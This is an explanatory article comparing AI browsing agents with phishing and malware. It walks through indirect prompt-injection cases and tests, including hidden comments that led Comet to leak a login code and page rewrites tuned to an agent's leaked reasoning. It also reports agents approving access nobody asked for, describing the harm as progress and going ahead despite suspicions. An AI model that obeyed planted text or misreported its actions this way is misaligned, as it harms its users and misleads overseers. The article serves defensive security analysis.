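# Security risks of AI browsing agents compared with phishing and malware

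## How do phishing, malware and browsing agents work?

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types or navigates on a user's behalf. For example, it might compare flights, fill in a registration form or find an invoice in a webmail account. Some agents are add-ons to an ordinary browser such as Google Chrome, while others are part of a browser built around them, such as Perplexity's Comet. The term "agentic browser" covers both. Many of these agents work in accounts where the user is already logged in, so an attacker who can steer the agent can use the user's access to those accounts.

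Phishing and malware are older threats that aim at the same access. Phishing deceives a person into giving up credentials, money or access, usually through a message and a fake page. Malware is code that runs on a victim's device against the victim's interests. Both threats, and the defences against them, have existed for decades. Most of these defences are based on the assumption that a person reads the page and that an attack uses either deception or a malicious program.

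### Phishing

A typical phishing attack starts with a message in which the attacker poses as a colleague, a bank or the IT department. The message usually comes by email, but *Phishing Guidance* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and the FBI, also lists text messages, chats on Slack, Teams or WhatsApp, and phone calls with a forged caller ID. The message links to a page that imitates a real login page. When the victim enters a username and password, the page sends them to the attacker, who then logs in at the real site.

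Many sites now ask for a second proof of identity, often a six-digit code sent to the user's phone, but attackers can get around this. CISA describes fake login pages that also ask for the code, which the attacker then enters at the real site. Some attackers who already have the password send repeated approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "yes" by accident or out of frustration.

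An attacker can also steal a session, which is the logged-in state that a site keeps for a user. After a login, the site gives the browser a small piece of data called a cookie, and the browser returns it with every later request so that the site can recognise the user. The site usually accepts the cookie as sufficient proof, so anyone with a copy is logged in too, without needing a password or code. A phishing page that relays traffic between the victim and the real site can keep a copy of the cookie issued when the login succeeds.

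### Malware

In the delivery stage, malware often arrives in the same kind of message, but the link or attachment leads to a file instead of a login form. The malware executes when the victim opens the file or when a macro, a small script inside an office document, runs and downloads the rest. It then tries to persist, for instance by setting itself to start whenever the computer does, and it may try to gain administrator rights. The payload, the part that does the harm, runs last. A payload designed for theft collects passwords, cookies or documents and sends them to the attacker.

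Browser extensions can also be malware. Bitdefender reported on at least 16 Chrome extensions that posed as productivity tools for ChatGPT. Users installed them willingly, and the extensions then copied session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in, to servers the attackers controlled. With a stolen token, an attacker could open the victim's ChatGPT account and chat history, and potentially connected services such as Slack or GitHub.

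Phishing can succeed on an uninfected computer because the victim takes the harmful action, whereas malware works only if the computer runs it.

### The layers of defence

Between the attacker and the account stand several defences, each of which inspects something different:

- Email filtering inspects a message's content and origin, including whether the sending server has permission to use the domain in the sender's address.
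- Lists of known bad addresses, such as Google Safe Browsing, compare a link's address with addresses that someone has already reported.
- Scanners fetch a page or open a file, usually on an isolated machine, and inspect what it contains and does (a site can try to fool them by cloaking, that is, by serving them a harmless version).
- Endpoint protection, the successor to plain antivirus software, inspects files and running programs on the device itself.
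- Multi-factor login inspects whether the person logging in has something besides the password, such as a phone or a hardware key.
- The same-origin policy is a browser rule that inspects which site a script belongs to before letting it read data from another page.

The first four defences have to recognise an attack, so a new address or an unfamiliar file may get through. The same-origin policy and the strongest kind of multi-factor login do not depend on recognising attacks. For login, CISA recommends methods based on the FIDO standard, in which the user's device or hardware key signs a challenge from the site. The signature is valid only for the site where the user registered the key, so if a look-alike page requests a signature, its owner cannot use it anywhere.

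Under the same-origin policy, browsers stop a script on one page from reading data from another unless both pages have the same origin, meaning the same scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Without this rule, a script on a recipe site could read the webmail that the user has open in the next tab. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. Two pages on the same host share an origin if both load over http on the default port, 80. Loading one of them over https, dropping the "www" from its host name or switching it to port 8080 gives it a different origin.

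The policy restricts automatic transfers by scripts. It allows a person to copy a paragraph from one site and paste it into another, since browser designers assume that people know what they are copying. Wang and colleagues start from this gap, because an agent that copies and pastes is neither a script nor a person.

### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model takes in text and images but produces only text, so an ordinary program called the harness views web pages and clicks buttons for it. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes the whole system as a loop of sensing, planning and acting that repeats until the task is done.

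The harness first captures the page as a screenshot, as text from the page's underlying code, or both. Raw code is unwieldy, and the HTML for a single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" can run to more than 100 lines (Vardanyan, 2025, *Building Browser Agents*). Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page for screen readers, where the same field takes up only a few lines and has the reference number 39.

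The harness then adds this description to the model's context, which is the full input it uses to produce its next output. The context also includes the developer's instructions about the agent's role, the user's request, a list of tools (navigate, enter text, submit a form) and a record of earlier steps. The model then chooses an action and outputs it as a structured command, such as "type this text into element 39". An agent that works from screenshots gives screen coordinates instead of an element number. The harness carries out the command, the page changes, and the loop starts again with a new observation.

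The record of earlier steps lets an agent carry a flight number from an email to an airline's site. Wang and colleagues point out that the record can also keep private data from one page available after the agent moves to a page with a different owner.

### Why page text can act as an instruction

The model processes the user's request and the page's text together in its context, as one long sequence of tokens (fragments of words or images). Developers label which part came from whom and train models to give the user's part priority. But the labels are only more input, and the priority is a tendency learned in training that usually holds but isn't guaranteed to.

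David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Developers solved this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never treats data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, since inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". On this view, developers can make models confuse data with instructions less often and limit the consequences, but may never eliminate the problem.

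Web pages are awkward to feed into such a channel because a page seldom has a single author. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites figures showing that 92% of pages include third parties, and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them, such as advertisers, analytics companies and embedded widgets. Pages also carry reviews and comments from anyone with an account. A browser tracks which origin each document came from and what each element can do, so a paragraph cannot submit a form, whatever its wording. A screenshot or text dump loses most of this information, and Iqbal notes that an advertisement and the site's own checkout button then both become plain text.

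Prompt injection is text that a third party plants in material an agent reads and that the agent treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it similarly, specifying that the third party is neither the user nor the AI. Security researchers often call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from users typing tricks into a chatbot themselves.

A harmless case from 2023 shows the mechanism. The AI researcher Mark Riedl put a short note on his academic web page asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. The note was in white text on a white background, so human visitors would not have seen it. Microsoft's Bing, which by then used a language model to answer questions from search results, read the note with the rest of the page and began to describe Riedl as a time travel expert. Riedl only had to edit his own page, without access to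 Bing or running code on anyone's machine. Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023) reprinted the story from the programmer Simon Willison.

### Four designs

An injected instruction could only make Bing give a silly answer, but its effect on other agents depends on what they can access. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) sorts browsing agents into extensions, local browsers and cloud services, and notes that in all three, untrusted web content goes straight to the model that decides the next action. Tools that only read pages are a fourth design.

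A page summariser reads pages and answers questions about them, but has no tools for clicking or typing. A full agent asked to "summarise this page" is not a summariser in this sense, because it still has those tools. OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome offers both kinds of mode. Its Chat mode gathers information from the user's open tabs, while its Work mode can also operate them, for example to send a message or download a file (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*).

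Extension agents run in the user's everyday browser and use its signed-in sessions. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes the purpose of its Chrome extension as working on sites where the user is already signed in, such as an internal company dashboard. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude in Chrome, takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* therefore recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also rules out purchases and account creation in every permission mode.

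The vendor of a full agentic browser controls both the browser and the agent. User and agent share the same windows, and the agent could in principle reach anything the browser holds, including history and saved passwords, though the vendor decides how much of that it may use. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes fairly cautious limits for Atlas, the company's former browser. The agent could not download files, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer, and a logged-out mode ignored existing cookies. Some desktop AI apps now contain a smaller browser of their own, which starts without the user's sessions. Anthropic offers an "Import cookies" button in the built-in browser of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, so that users can stay signed in to their sites. This works because a copied cookie can keep a session signed in from another browser,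 which is also why attackers steal cookies.

A cloud agent runs its browser on the vendor's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps its own cookies and has no access to the tabs, history, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device. This limits what the agent can reach, but the user can give it more access by signing in to a site. The user types the password into a secure form that the model cannot see, and the agent then continues in the signed-in session, which stays available for later tasks until it expires. On that site, a cloud agent can have much the same authority as an extension.

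OpenAI folded its early cloud agent, Operator, into ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users of that product to ChatGPT Work and the cloud browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the last day for Atlas and directed its users to the desktop app and the Chrome extension. Security tests of Operator or Atlas therefore describe products that nobody can use any more, although the designs survive under other names.

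## What changes when an attack is aimed at an agent instead of a person?

An attacker can hijack a browsing agent by putting the right text where the agent will read it, without having to fool a person or run a program on anyone's device.

### One theft, three ways

Suppose an attacker wants a user's bank details, meaning the account number, the balance and, if possible, a way into the account. With a phishing email, the theft goes like this:

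1. The attacker registers a web address that resembles the bank's and copies its login page. This takes a domain name and some hosting. Companies that watch new registrations for look-alike names can spot it.
2. The attacker emails the link, which takes the user's address and a message that gets past the mail filter. Both the filter and the user can inspect the message.
3. The user types a password and login code into the fake page. The attacker needs the user to believe the page. The browser's list of bad addresses may block it, and a password manager won't offer the saved password on the wrong domain.
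4. The attacker logs in at the real bank before the code expires. The bank can see an unfamiliar device.

With password-stealing malware, the user's mistake comes earlier and the program does the rest:

1. The attacker sends a file, which takes a program that antivirus software does not yet recognise and a pretext for opening it. Mail filters and scanners can inspect the file.
2. The user opens it and the program runs, provided the operating system allows it. Endpoint protection can see the new process.
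3. The program copies saved passwords and cookies to the attacker's server. It needs access to the browser's files and a network connection. Endpoint protection may notice an odd program reading the password store, and a company's network monitoring may notice the upload.
4. The attacker uses a password or cookie at the bank. The bank can again see an unfamiliar device, although a copied cookie may avoid the login page.

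The agent version follows a demonstration from 2025 against Perplexity's Comet. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe how their team at the browser maker Brave got Comet to read a one-time login code in the user's signed-in Gmail and post it on Reddit. With a bank as the target, the steps would be:

1. The attacker posts a comment containing instructions on a public page, which takes an account on that site. Moderators can see the comment if they look closely. Brave's team hid theirs behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
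2. A user opens the page and asks the agent for a summary. The attacker needs someone with a vulnerable agent to come by, and does nothing at this stage. The request is genuine, so a defender has nothing to catch.
3. The agent opens the bank's site and reads the account page. The attacker needs the user to be signed in and the agent to have permission to open other sites. The bank receives requests from the customer's usual browser in a valid session. The user may see the tab change, and the agent's vendor may hold a record of the steps.
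4. The agent posts the details as a reply to the comment. The attacker needs some outgoing channel like this one. The reply is public, so moderators and the user could both find it.

The attack is most likely to fail at the third step. Banks usually sign customers out after a few idle minutes, whereas webmail can stay signed in for weeks, so a mailbox is an easier target. It is often a better one too, because password resets and login codes arrive there. Phishing and malware give the attacker a credential to use later, whereas a hijacked agent carries out one task in the user's name and gives the attacker lasting access only if the task itself grants it.

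Banks already have trouble with the third step even when no attacker is involved. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that major US banks are detecting third-party agents inside customer accounts, generally because customers have shared their logins. Many banks cannot tell whether the user directed a given action. Several now restrict such agents, and most are moving towards read-only access. Read-only access would stop a hijacked agent from transferring money, but it would not prevent the theft in this example, which only requires reading.

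| | Phishing | Malware | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is deceived | The user | Usually the user, into opening or installing something; nobody, if the attacker exploits a software flaw | The agent, while the user's own request is genuine |
| How the attack arrives | A message and a fake page | A file, a download or a browser extension | Text in a page, email or document that the agent reads |
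| Payload | A form that captures what the user enters | Code | An instruction in ordinary language |
| Whose authority | The user's, after the attacker logs in with stolen credentials | The user's rights on the device, sometimes an administrator's | The user's, through sessions the agent can use |
| What the victim can notice | An odd sender or web address | A security warning, or nothing | A detour, if the user is watching; otherwise perhaps nothing |
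| What evidence remains | The message, the fake site, a login from a new device | The file, its processes and its network traffic | The planted text until someone deletes it, and the agent's record of steps; the service's log resembles normal use |
| How far one attack scales | To many inboxes, but it must fool each person separately | To many devices that can run the same code | To every agent that reads the text, with success depending on the product, the task and the open sessions |

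### The confused deputy

The agent in this theft is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held Tymshare's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

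Every check in the story gave the correct result. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to specify which one applied to a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user without rights to the billing file would have had no token to give the compiler, and the file's name alone would not have granted access.

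*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) calls an agentic browser "a textbook confused deputy". In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) divides the problem as Hardy did: the session supplies the authority, the page's author chooses what to use it on, and nothing checks the choice against the authority.

Hossen tested this in June 2026 with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about billing exports. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as a step holding up the work. The agent followed the link and approved a third-party app's access to the user's account. In another scenario, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs, while the agent never attempted it in 92 runs with a harmless note.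 The setup favoured the attacker because Hossen ran the server, which never asked for a password or second confirmation. The results still supported the deputy diagnosis. When the server compared each request with what the user's task had named, it refused the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, even though the agent sent it every time.

Attacks on agents resemble an older web attack, cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the victim's cookies. Sites block this by checking that the request came from their own form. That check does not stop an attack through an agent, because the agent opens the real form and submits it.

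The comparison with Hardy's compiler is inexact in some respects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its context, and that the attacker's request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command to a program. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the agent's confusion is about what the user intended, whereas the classical deputy's is about whom it is serving. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, with the example of an employee who is not allowed to see salary data but gets it through a company agent that is. That employee is exceeding their permissions, whereas the user of a hijacked browsing agent is entitled to use the account and is the victim of the attack.

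According to David C, a language model is "inherently confusable", unlike Hardy's compiler, so developers should concentrate on limiting what the model can do. Hossen's result fits this advice, since the server refused even though the model stayed just as confused.

### Why the attacker may not need to contact the victim

Phishing filters can inspect the message an attacker sends the victim, but an attempt to hijack an agent may not involve one. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who cannot run code or take over a session and can only place content where agents will read it, in comments, reviews, advertisements, forum posts, emails or shared documents. The researchers built a travel site called City-Explorer, posted comments on it as the attacker and asked four agents to do ordinary jobs such as summarising the page. Most of the comments were written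 to look like help with the user's task, such as a notice that the page was out of date, and did not openly tell the agent to abandon it.

The team listed nine kinds of payload. Four need no special access and apply to every type of agent: making it stop early, trapping it in a loop, sending it to another site and having it report false information. The more damaging ones depend on what the agent can reach. An agent running as a browser extension could join a video call with the camera on if the user had already let the meeting site use the camera. An agent in a fresh local browser had no such permission, but could read a file from the computer and send it out.

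In further trials with the open-source agent Browser Use, running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. OpenAI's Operator, since retired, was already harder to hijack. It usually asked before posting anything, and the team got it to post an unwanted comment only after the user had told it to handle the whole job alone.

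Advertisements give the attacker some control over who is targeted, because ad networks can select groups such as the customers of a particular bank. Search results are another route, and Mark Riedl's note about time travel reached Bing's users that way. With email, the attacker still has to send a message, but the user doesn't have to open it if they ask an agent to summarise the invoices in their inbox.

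In exchange for this convenience, the attacker gives up control over the target and the timing, which a phisher can choose. Someone who plants a comment has to wait for an agent whose task leads to that page, whose user is signed in to something valuable and whose permissions allow the next step. Most readers of the comment will be useless to the attacker, but posting it takes almost no money or effort.

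### What the victim notices

A crude hijacking leaves the user's task unfinished, which is a sign that something went wrong. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid this. It spreads three short notes across the pages an agent would visit. The notes lead the agent off its route, present the attacker's task as a condition of the user's task, and then send the agent back to finish the user's task. On long tasks, a DeepSeek-V3.1 agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's in 47.62% of runs, compared with 17.46% for the best of six earlier attacks. In those runs, a user who checked only the result would have had no reason for suspicion. But on one set of medium-length tasks, the agent finished the user's task in about 42% of attacked runs, down from 92% without an attack, so many victims would have found the work undone.

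The agent may report the harm as progress. In one of Hossen's runs, GPT-5.5 told the user it had checked the access request and approved it so that the export could go ahead. A careful reader would catch this, but someone who delegated the task to save time may not read carefully.

The best evidence is usually the agent's log, if the vendor or the user's employer keeps one. David C recommends recording the model's full inputs and outputs as well as its tool calls, and paying attention to failed calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failed calls may be the earliest sign of an attack.

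### Do identical agents make attacks scale better?

People differ in what fools them, but everyone who uses the same version of an agent has the same model and harness. This uniformity mainly changes how widely the outcomes of attacks vary. It also means, to some extent, that an attack that works on one user will work on every other.

Suppose 1,000 people receive a phishing email and each has a 3% chance of falling for it. The attacker will probably get about 30 victims. If 1,000 identical agents read a comment that has a 3% chance of working on that product, the expected number is also 30, but the outcome is either 1,000 victims or, much more probably, none. Anyone can install the same agent, so the attacker can improve those odds by rewording the comment until it works on their own copy. They can't rehearse this way against a stranger's judgement.

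Real agents are less uniform than this. On the same pages, Hossen's note worked in 10 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4 of 10 on GPT-5.4. A less direct note in small print worked in 4 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and none on GPT-5.4. Even on one model, identical text can work in some runs and fail in others. Users also differ in their tasks, permissions and open sessions.

However, some attacks carry over between products. Shapira and colleagues found that their simpler payloads often worked on different models without changes, while complex ones sometimes needed slight rewording. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX made all six AI browsers it tested leak data by disguising the request as part of a game. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026)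 describes a malicious-extension technique that could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. BragJack does not fit neatly into one column of the table above, since the extension is malware and the agent is its tool.

Uniformity also helps defenders, because a vendor can update every copy of an agent at once, which nobody can do for people. How much this helps depends on the flaw. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, which started built-in tasks such as reading Gmail after a user's click without checking that the click was real, so another extension could fake it. This is an ordinary programming error, and a check for real clicks would fix it for everyone who gets the update.

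A model's tendency to follow planted text is harder to patch than a bug in conventional code. Perplexity had an initial fix for the Comet attack two days after Brave reported it in July 2025. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day, believed the problem was solved on August 13, and learned after publishing on August 20 that it was not. Most of the vendors in LayerX's test had not fixed their browsers when Horne wrote in June 2026. Attackers therefore do benefit from all copies of a given product and version sharing the same weakness, but vendors can rely on fixing all those copies at once mainly when the bug is in conventional code.

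### The case for continuity

Much of this resembles attacks on people. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who co-led a study of seven agentic browsers, said that to some extent these are "the same attacks you would do against a human, but tailored for machines". The fake notices in *Mind the Web* are pretexts of the kind phishers use. Hossen's access grant has a direct precedent in consent phishing, where an attacker registers an app and lures a signed-in person into pressing "approve" on the provider's real consent page. Both attacks use the same screen and button, and both give the attacker lasting access.

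Kohlbrenner acknowledged that his comparison has a limit, since agents still fall for attacks that people would not. Few people would read a stranger's comment on Reddit, fetch a login code from their own email and post it as a reply. Comet did this after one click on a summary button. A phisher's skills carry over to agents, but the attacks can be much less plausible and still succeed.

An attack on an agent can also become an attack on its user. In 49 of the 53 runs where Hossen's server refused the access request, the agent passed the instruction on to the user by listing approval of the request as a next step in its final answer. A user who followed this advice from their own assistant would grant the access themselves.

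## Do browsing agents fall for ordinary phishing pages?

Browsing agents fall for fake shops and fake login pages, but the rate depends heavily on the model, what the page asks for and the test's design. GPT-5.6 Luna gave away account data in about half the runs of one late-2026 test and fell for 6% of the phishing pages in another.

A phishing page only has to misrepresent who runs it, whereas the planted comments in the previous section work by giving the agent instructions. If a user asks an agent to buy a watch and it buys one from a fake shop, a check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request may find nothing wrong.

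### Guardio's tests of Comet

Guardio's *Scamlexity* (August 2025) reports three tests of Perplexity's Comet. Guardio sells protection against online scams, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

For the first test, Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, then opened the shop in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. Comet put the watch in the cart and filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, without asking for confirmation. In other runs, Comet asked the user to finish the checkout or refused because the site looked suspicious. Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but gives no counts, so the result shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

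The second test used a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo. It had been online for several days, and Google Safe Browsing still did not flag it. The team sent the link from a new ProtonMail address, in an email that claimed to come from an investment manager at the bank. Comet listed the email as a task, opened the link, asked the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. The user still gives away the password, but they never see the sender's address or the link, which are the usual clues, and the request comes from their own assistant.

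The third test adapted a scam in which a fake captcha (a puzzle for telling people from bots) tricks people into running malicious code. In Guardio's version, a scammer posing as a doctor's office sends a link to blood test results, and the user asks Comet to deal with it. Comet would normally leave a captcha to the user, but hidden text on the page led it to click a button that downloaded a file, so the attack was partly a prompt injection. The file was harmless, but Guardio points out that it could have been malware, although malware would still have to run before it did any damage.

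### AgentBait

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how often such deception works by testing a family of attacks they call AgentBait on five open-source agents: Browser Use, Skyvern, Agent-E, SeeAct and LiteWebAgent. All five ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The team built 500 tasks in everyday settings such as shopping, job applications and email. On a typical page, the last step of a survey might be to enter a bank card number.

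The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average, with little difference between the five agents (62.6% to 72.0%). Lures that looked like the next step of the task worked in 76.0% of runs, and lures that impersonated a trusted organisation worked in 75.8%. Urgency, which is common in phishing emails, was the least effective lure at 62.6%. The agents granted unnecessary permissions, such as camera access, in 80.9% of runs but gave out ID or card numbers in only 56.4%. The overall average therefore combines serious losses with less serious outcomes, such as agreeing to location tracking, which many people also accept.

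The researchers classify each attack by two properties. Environment consistency depends on whether the page contradicts facts the agent already has, such as the bank's real address. Intention consistency depends on whether the requested action contradicts the user's goal, goes beyond it or matches it. Intention consistency mattered far more. Attacks succeeded about 54% of the time when the action contradicted the goal, 74% when it went beyond the goal and 81% when it matched. Contradicting known facts lowered the success rate by only two or three percentage points.

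The team's defence, Supervisor, checks both properties before the agent carries out a risky action. It uses a language model to compare the page with the facts in the agent's instructions. For example, it checks whether a reply is going to the employer's real address or to one with an extra letter. It also works out from the user's request which actions the task permits and how sensitive the submitted data may be, and blocks anything outside those limits.

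Wu and colleagues report that Supervisor cut the attack success rate by 78.1% on average, which would leave a rate of about 15%. With it, tasks took 7.7% longer, and the completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt was the weakest of the five defences they compared.

Supervisor needs specific user instructions to check a page's requests against. In the team's own example, it blocked a request for an ID number because the instructions stated that the job application required no sensitive information, a detail few real users would think to include. It failed when instructions were vague, since "complete the form" gives no grounds for rejecting an extra field.

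### LoginTrap

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied fake login requests that interrupt an unrelated task. They copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up that presented logging in as necessary to continue. An AI system wrote the pop-up's text based on the page's content, without knowing the user's task, and revised it until two stand-in models fell for it. Agents could dismiss the pop-up with a close button. The 1,175 tasks were ordinary, such as finding or comparing information.

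Browser Use agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 clicked through to the fake login page in an average of 93% of runs and entered sensitive data there in 86%. Every page worked on every model at least once in nine attempts. When GPT-4o was tested with different agent designs, the attacks' success rate ranged from 68% to 89% and averaged 79%. Existing defences reduced the leaks but did not stop them.

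This setup favours the attacker, because Guo and colleagues put the sensitive data into the agent's instructions. Some products, such as OpenAI's cloud browser, keep passwords away from the model, so the agent can't enter them on a fake page. It could still lead the user to the page, as Comet did.

### Do newer models do better?

Two studies from late 2026 used more recent models, and they seem to disagree. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with invented accounts in a simulated browser. In one part of the test, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, so the agent was the only remaining check. When the link led to a fake or unsafe page, Claude Sonnet 5 gave away account data in 19.9% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.2%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 49.9% and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B in 76.7%.

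One of the eight kinds of bad page had the correct address but an unencrypted connection. This would let someone on the network read the password, but it isn't phishing in the usual sense. Opus 4.8 submitted data to 90.6% of the unencrypted pages, compared with 9.4% of those with a misspelt address. Without the unencrypted pages, its overall rate would be about 23%.

When the user only asked for help sorting an inbox, Opus 4.8 leaked data in 1.8% of runs. But it also failed to act on 88.3% of the genuine requests, so much of this safety came from inaction. A careful person who distrusts an email from the bank can check on the bank's real site. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents would do the same when the real address was in their records. The best model, GPT-5-mini, did so in 27.7% of cases, and Opus 4.8 never did.

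*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites, mostly from sites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported. It tested six models, most of them fast, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of the six, went through with the scam in 11% of cases, compared with 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the worst. The agents also completed at least 94% of tasks on legitimate sites, so they were not avoiding scams by refusing everything.

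The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that involved a payment but only 2% of those that requested a password, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Investment fraud (34%) and shops that never deliver (31%) succeeded most often. Pages that the researchers classed as credential phishing succeeded in 7% of cases, and in 6% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The same model probably did so much worse in CredLeakBench because the clues were different. The bad pages in CredLeakBench had a wrong address, a mismatch between page and address, or an insecure connection. In ScamWorld, every site showed a sign of fraud in its content before the final step, and the researchers had added that sign on about half the sites. Hiding the web address from the agents in ScamWorld made little difference, which suggests that agents judge a page mainly by its content. A classic phishing page copies a real login page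 almost perfectly and differs mainly in its address, so the 7% figure may be optimistic for the best-made fakes.

Helping agents check addresses seems to work. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official domain and told it to compare addresses, its leak rate on user-supplied links fell from 71.9% to 22.4%.

### Spotting a scam and going ahead anyway

Browsing agents can submit sensitive data to a phishing page even when they suspect it is a scam. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 91 fake sites. Without safety guidance, agents submitted critical data, such as a social security number, card number or password, in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash, the highest rate of the four. The title comes from a message in which Llama 4 Scout reported its suspicion after submitting the data.

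The researchers then told the agents to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe. When agents described the site as suspicious in their reasoning, they still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% when they did not.

ScamWorld found a similar gap in newer models. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. In 45% of the successful scams, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a rental deposit that would go to a private individual, but paid it even though the website said it would not count towards the rent. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually gave the user's request as the reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees.

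Wu and colleagues tried adding one sentence for three models, warning that some sites may be scams. This cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points and lowered completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points. The models evidently could recognise most of these scams but didn't always do so while working on a task.

### Refining a fake page against the agent's reasoning

An agent that explains its suspicions can also help an attacker. For *AgenticBlabbering*, a later report on Comet, Guardio intercepted the traffic between its own copy of the browser and Perplexity's servers. This traffic contained more of the agent's reasoning than the user sees, including why a page looked suspicious. Guardio gave these reasons to another AI system, which rewrote the page and tried again.

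The test page was a crude fake of a pet shop site where the user wanted to log in and request a refund. Comet rejected the first three versions, objecting first to the page's appearance, then to its credibility, and then to its manipulative wording. It accepted the fourth, entered the login details and reported submitting a refund form that did not exist. The process took less than four minutes. Guardio describes only this one successful run, so it is unclear how reliably the method works or whether the final page would fool Comet every time.

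Phishers learn much less from people than attackers can learn from an agent. A phisher can send out several versions of an email and count the clicks, but the people who delete it don't explain what made them suspicious. Each attempt also risks being reported to the IT department or the browser's list of bad sites, whereas an attacker can test on a private copy of the agent without alerting anyone.

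Guardio recommends that agents stop without saying exactly why. This would slow attackers down, but anyone with a copy of the agent could still see whether a page passed. Hiding the reasoning can also hide concerns from whoever monitors the agent. In ScamWorld, when an agent raised a concern but went ahead, the concern often appeared only in its reasoning, so someone monitoring only its messages would have missed it. A vendor could keep the reasoning on its own servers, where its monitoring systems can read it but an attacker can't.

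### How does this compare with people?

Two large studies measured how employees respond to simulated phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of a US hospital system for eight months. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020.

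| Study | Who or what faced the attack | Starting point | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Hospital employees | An email in the inbox | Clicking the link | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the email |
| Hydari and colleagues | University employees | An email in the inbox | Clicking the link; submitting credentials | 12.47%; 2.99% |
| AgentBait | Five agents on GPT-4o | A page with a lure | Taking the harmful action | 67.5% on average |
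| LoginTrap | Four models | A page with a login pop-up | Entering sensitive data | 86% on average |
| CredLeakBench | Seven models | A request to sign in at a bad link | Submitting account data | 19.9% to 76.7% |
| ScamWorld | Six models | A scam site | Paying, or giving data or access | 11% to 35% |

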